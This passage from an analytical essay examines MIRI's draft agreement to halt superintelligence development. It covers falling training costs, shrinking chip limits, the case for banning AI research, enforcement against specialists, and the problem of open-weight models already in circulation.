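Cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did before 2021, the project in the first column would cost about $1 million after five years instead of $4.1 million. The draft agreement would slow the improvement in chips by restricting research on better AI chips.

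There are three reasons not to take the table literally. First, Ho and colleagues measured how quickly developers matched abilities that AI already had, and nobody has built a superintelligence to match. Second, better methods don't reduce specialists' wages. Third, the trend can't continue forever, because if costs fell threefold every year, a billion-dollar project would cost 29 cents after twenty years. Nobody knows where the trend will stop, though. MIRI notes that today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

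Falling costs also mean that MIRI's limit on chips couldn't stay at 16 H100s. If costs fell by two-thirds each year, governments would have to lower the limit to about five H100s after one year and two after two years to keep preventing the same abilities. MIRI says an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would fall to the power of an ordinary home computer after about three and a half to five years. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor home computers, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

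### Why advocates want to ban research too

A ban on training large models would probably slow the decline in costs even if research stayed legal. Developers found the improvements that Ho and colleagues measured while companies were spending heavily on experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final training runs. If lawful sales of new models no longer paid for such work, most of it would presumably stop.

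However, a long ban would need to slow research drastically. Suppose ten years under the ban brought only as much progress as one year does now. At the threefold rate, the $1 billion project would still cost $577 million after five years and $111 million after twenty, which might be tolerable. At the sixteenfold rate, it would cost only $3.9 million after twenty years. MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades, so it can't rely on the loss of funding alone.

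Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues, whom MIRI cites, estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the operations needed fell steadily, a government could lower its limits in time, but a jump might come without warning. Researchers might also find a different way to build AI that needs few specialised chips, and then limits on chips would hardly matter.

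For these reasons MIRI would ban the most dangerous research and monitor related work. The draft covers research on making general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as on better AI chips and training methods that would undermine inspections. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. MIRI calls these restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that if governments limited only computing, better methods would still make AI more powerful.

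Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is legally secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would probably face the same free-speech challenge, and the ideas it would restrict are already much more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946.

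There are few enough leading researchers to make enforcement conceivable. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who then headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. If 5 per cent of 150 people were willing to work illegally, a secret project could recruit seven or eight.

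Inspectors could interview these specialists and track where they worked. Governments could also pay them to do other work. In 1994 an international centre began funding peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. The same approach would make recruiting for an illegal AI project more expensive, because the specialists would have good lawful jobs to lose.

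But a much larger group could make useful discoveries. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice large research projects but admits that a few people with ordinary computers could escape attention. In his talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. The ban would probably work best against research that needs a large budget and worst against ideas that someone can test cheaply.

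If the ban on research works, it greatly strengthens the market argument, because F stays high for much longer. But the argument then also depends on police and intelligence agencies. Removing the market incentive was originally attractive because it would leave these agencies little to do, but they would have to supervise thousands of researchers to keep development expensive.

### Models that anyone can already download

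Some companies release their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People who have downloaded these open-weight models can keep copies even if the law later forbids it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these had open weights or soon would. MIRI doesn't think governments could stop people from using them, so the draft agreement includes no measures to do so.

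Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of expensive training for free. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, repeating the final training of DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $4 million, but someone who starts from the released model pays only for further training. This is why the draft sets a lower limit for further training of old models, 10²³ operations, than for training new ones. Training up to that limit would cost about $100,000, and 16 H100s could do it in 73 days, so cost would deter even fewer people than at the limit for new models.

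Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people could study how existing language models work and use what they learn to invent more efficient methods. A ban on publishing new research would leave those models in circulation, so it could only make such study illegal and deprive the people doing it of colleagues and funding.

How much publicly released models would help a secret project depends on what they can do when a ban begins. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. If a model that could do advanced AI research by itself became public, governments would also have to control how people used it. Anyone with a copy could keep improving AI methods without a large staff, and wouldn't have to recruit specialists who might refuse or report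 the project. MIRI thinks AI might be able to do such research within a few years of 2025. A government that passed a ban after such a model was released couldn't recall the copies.
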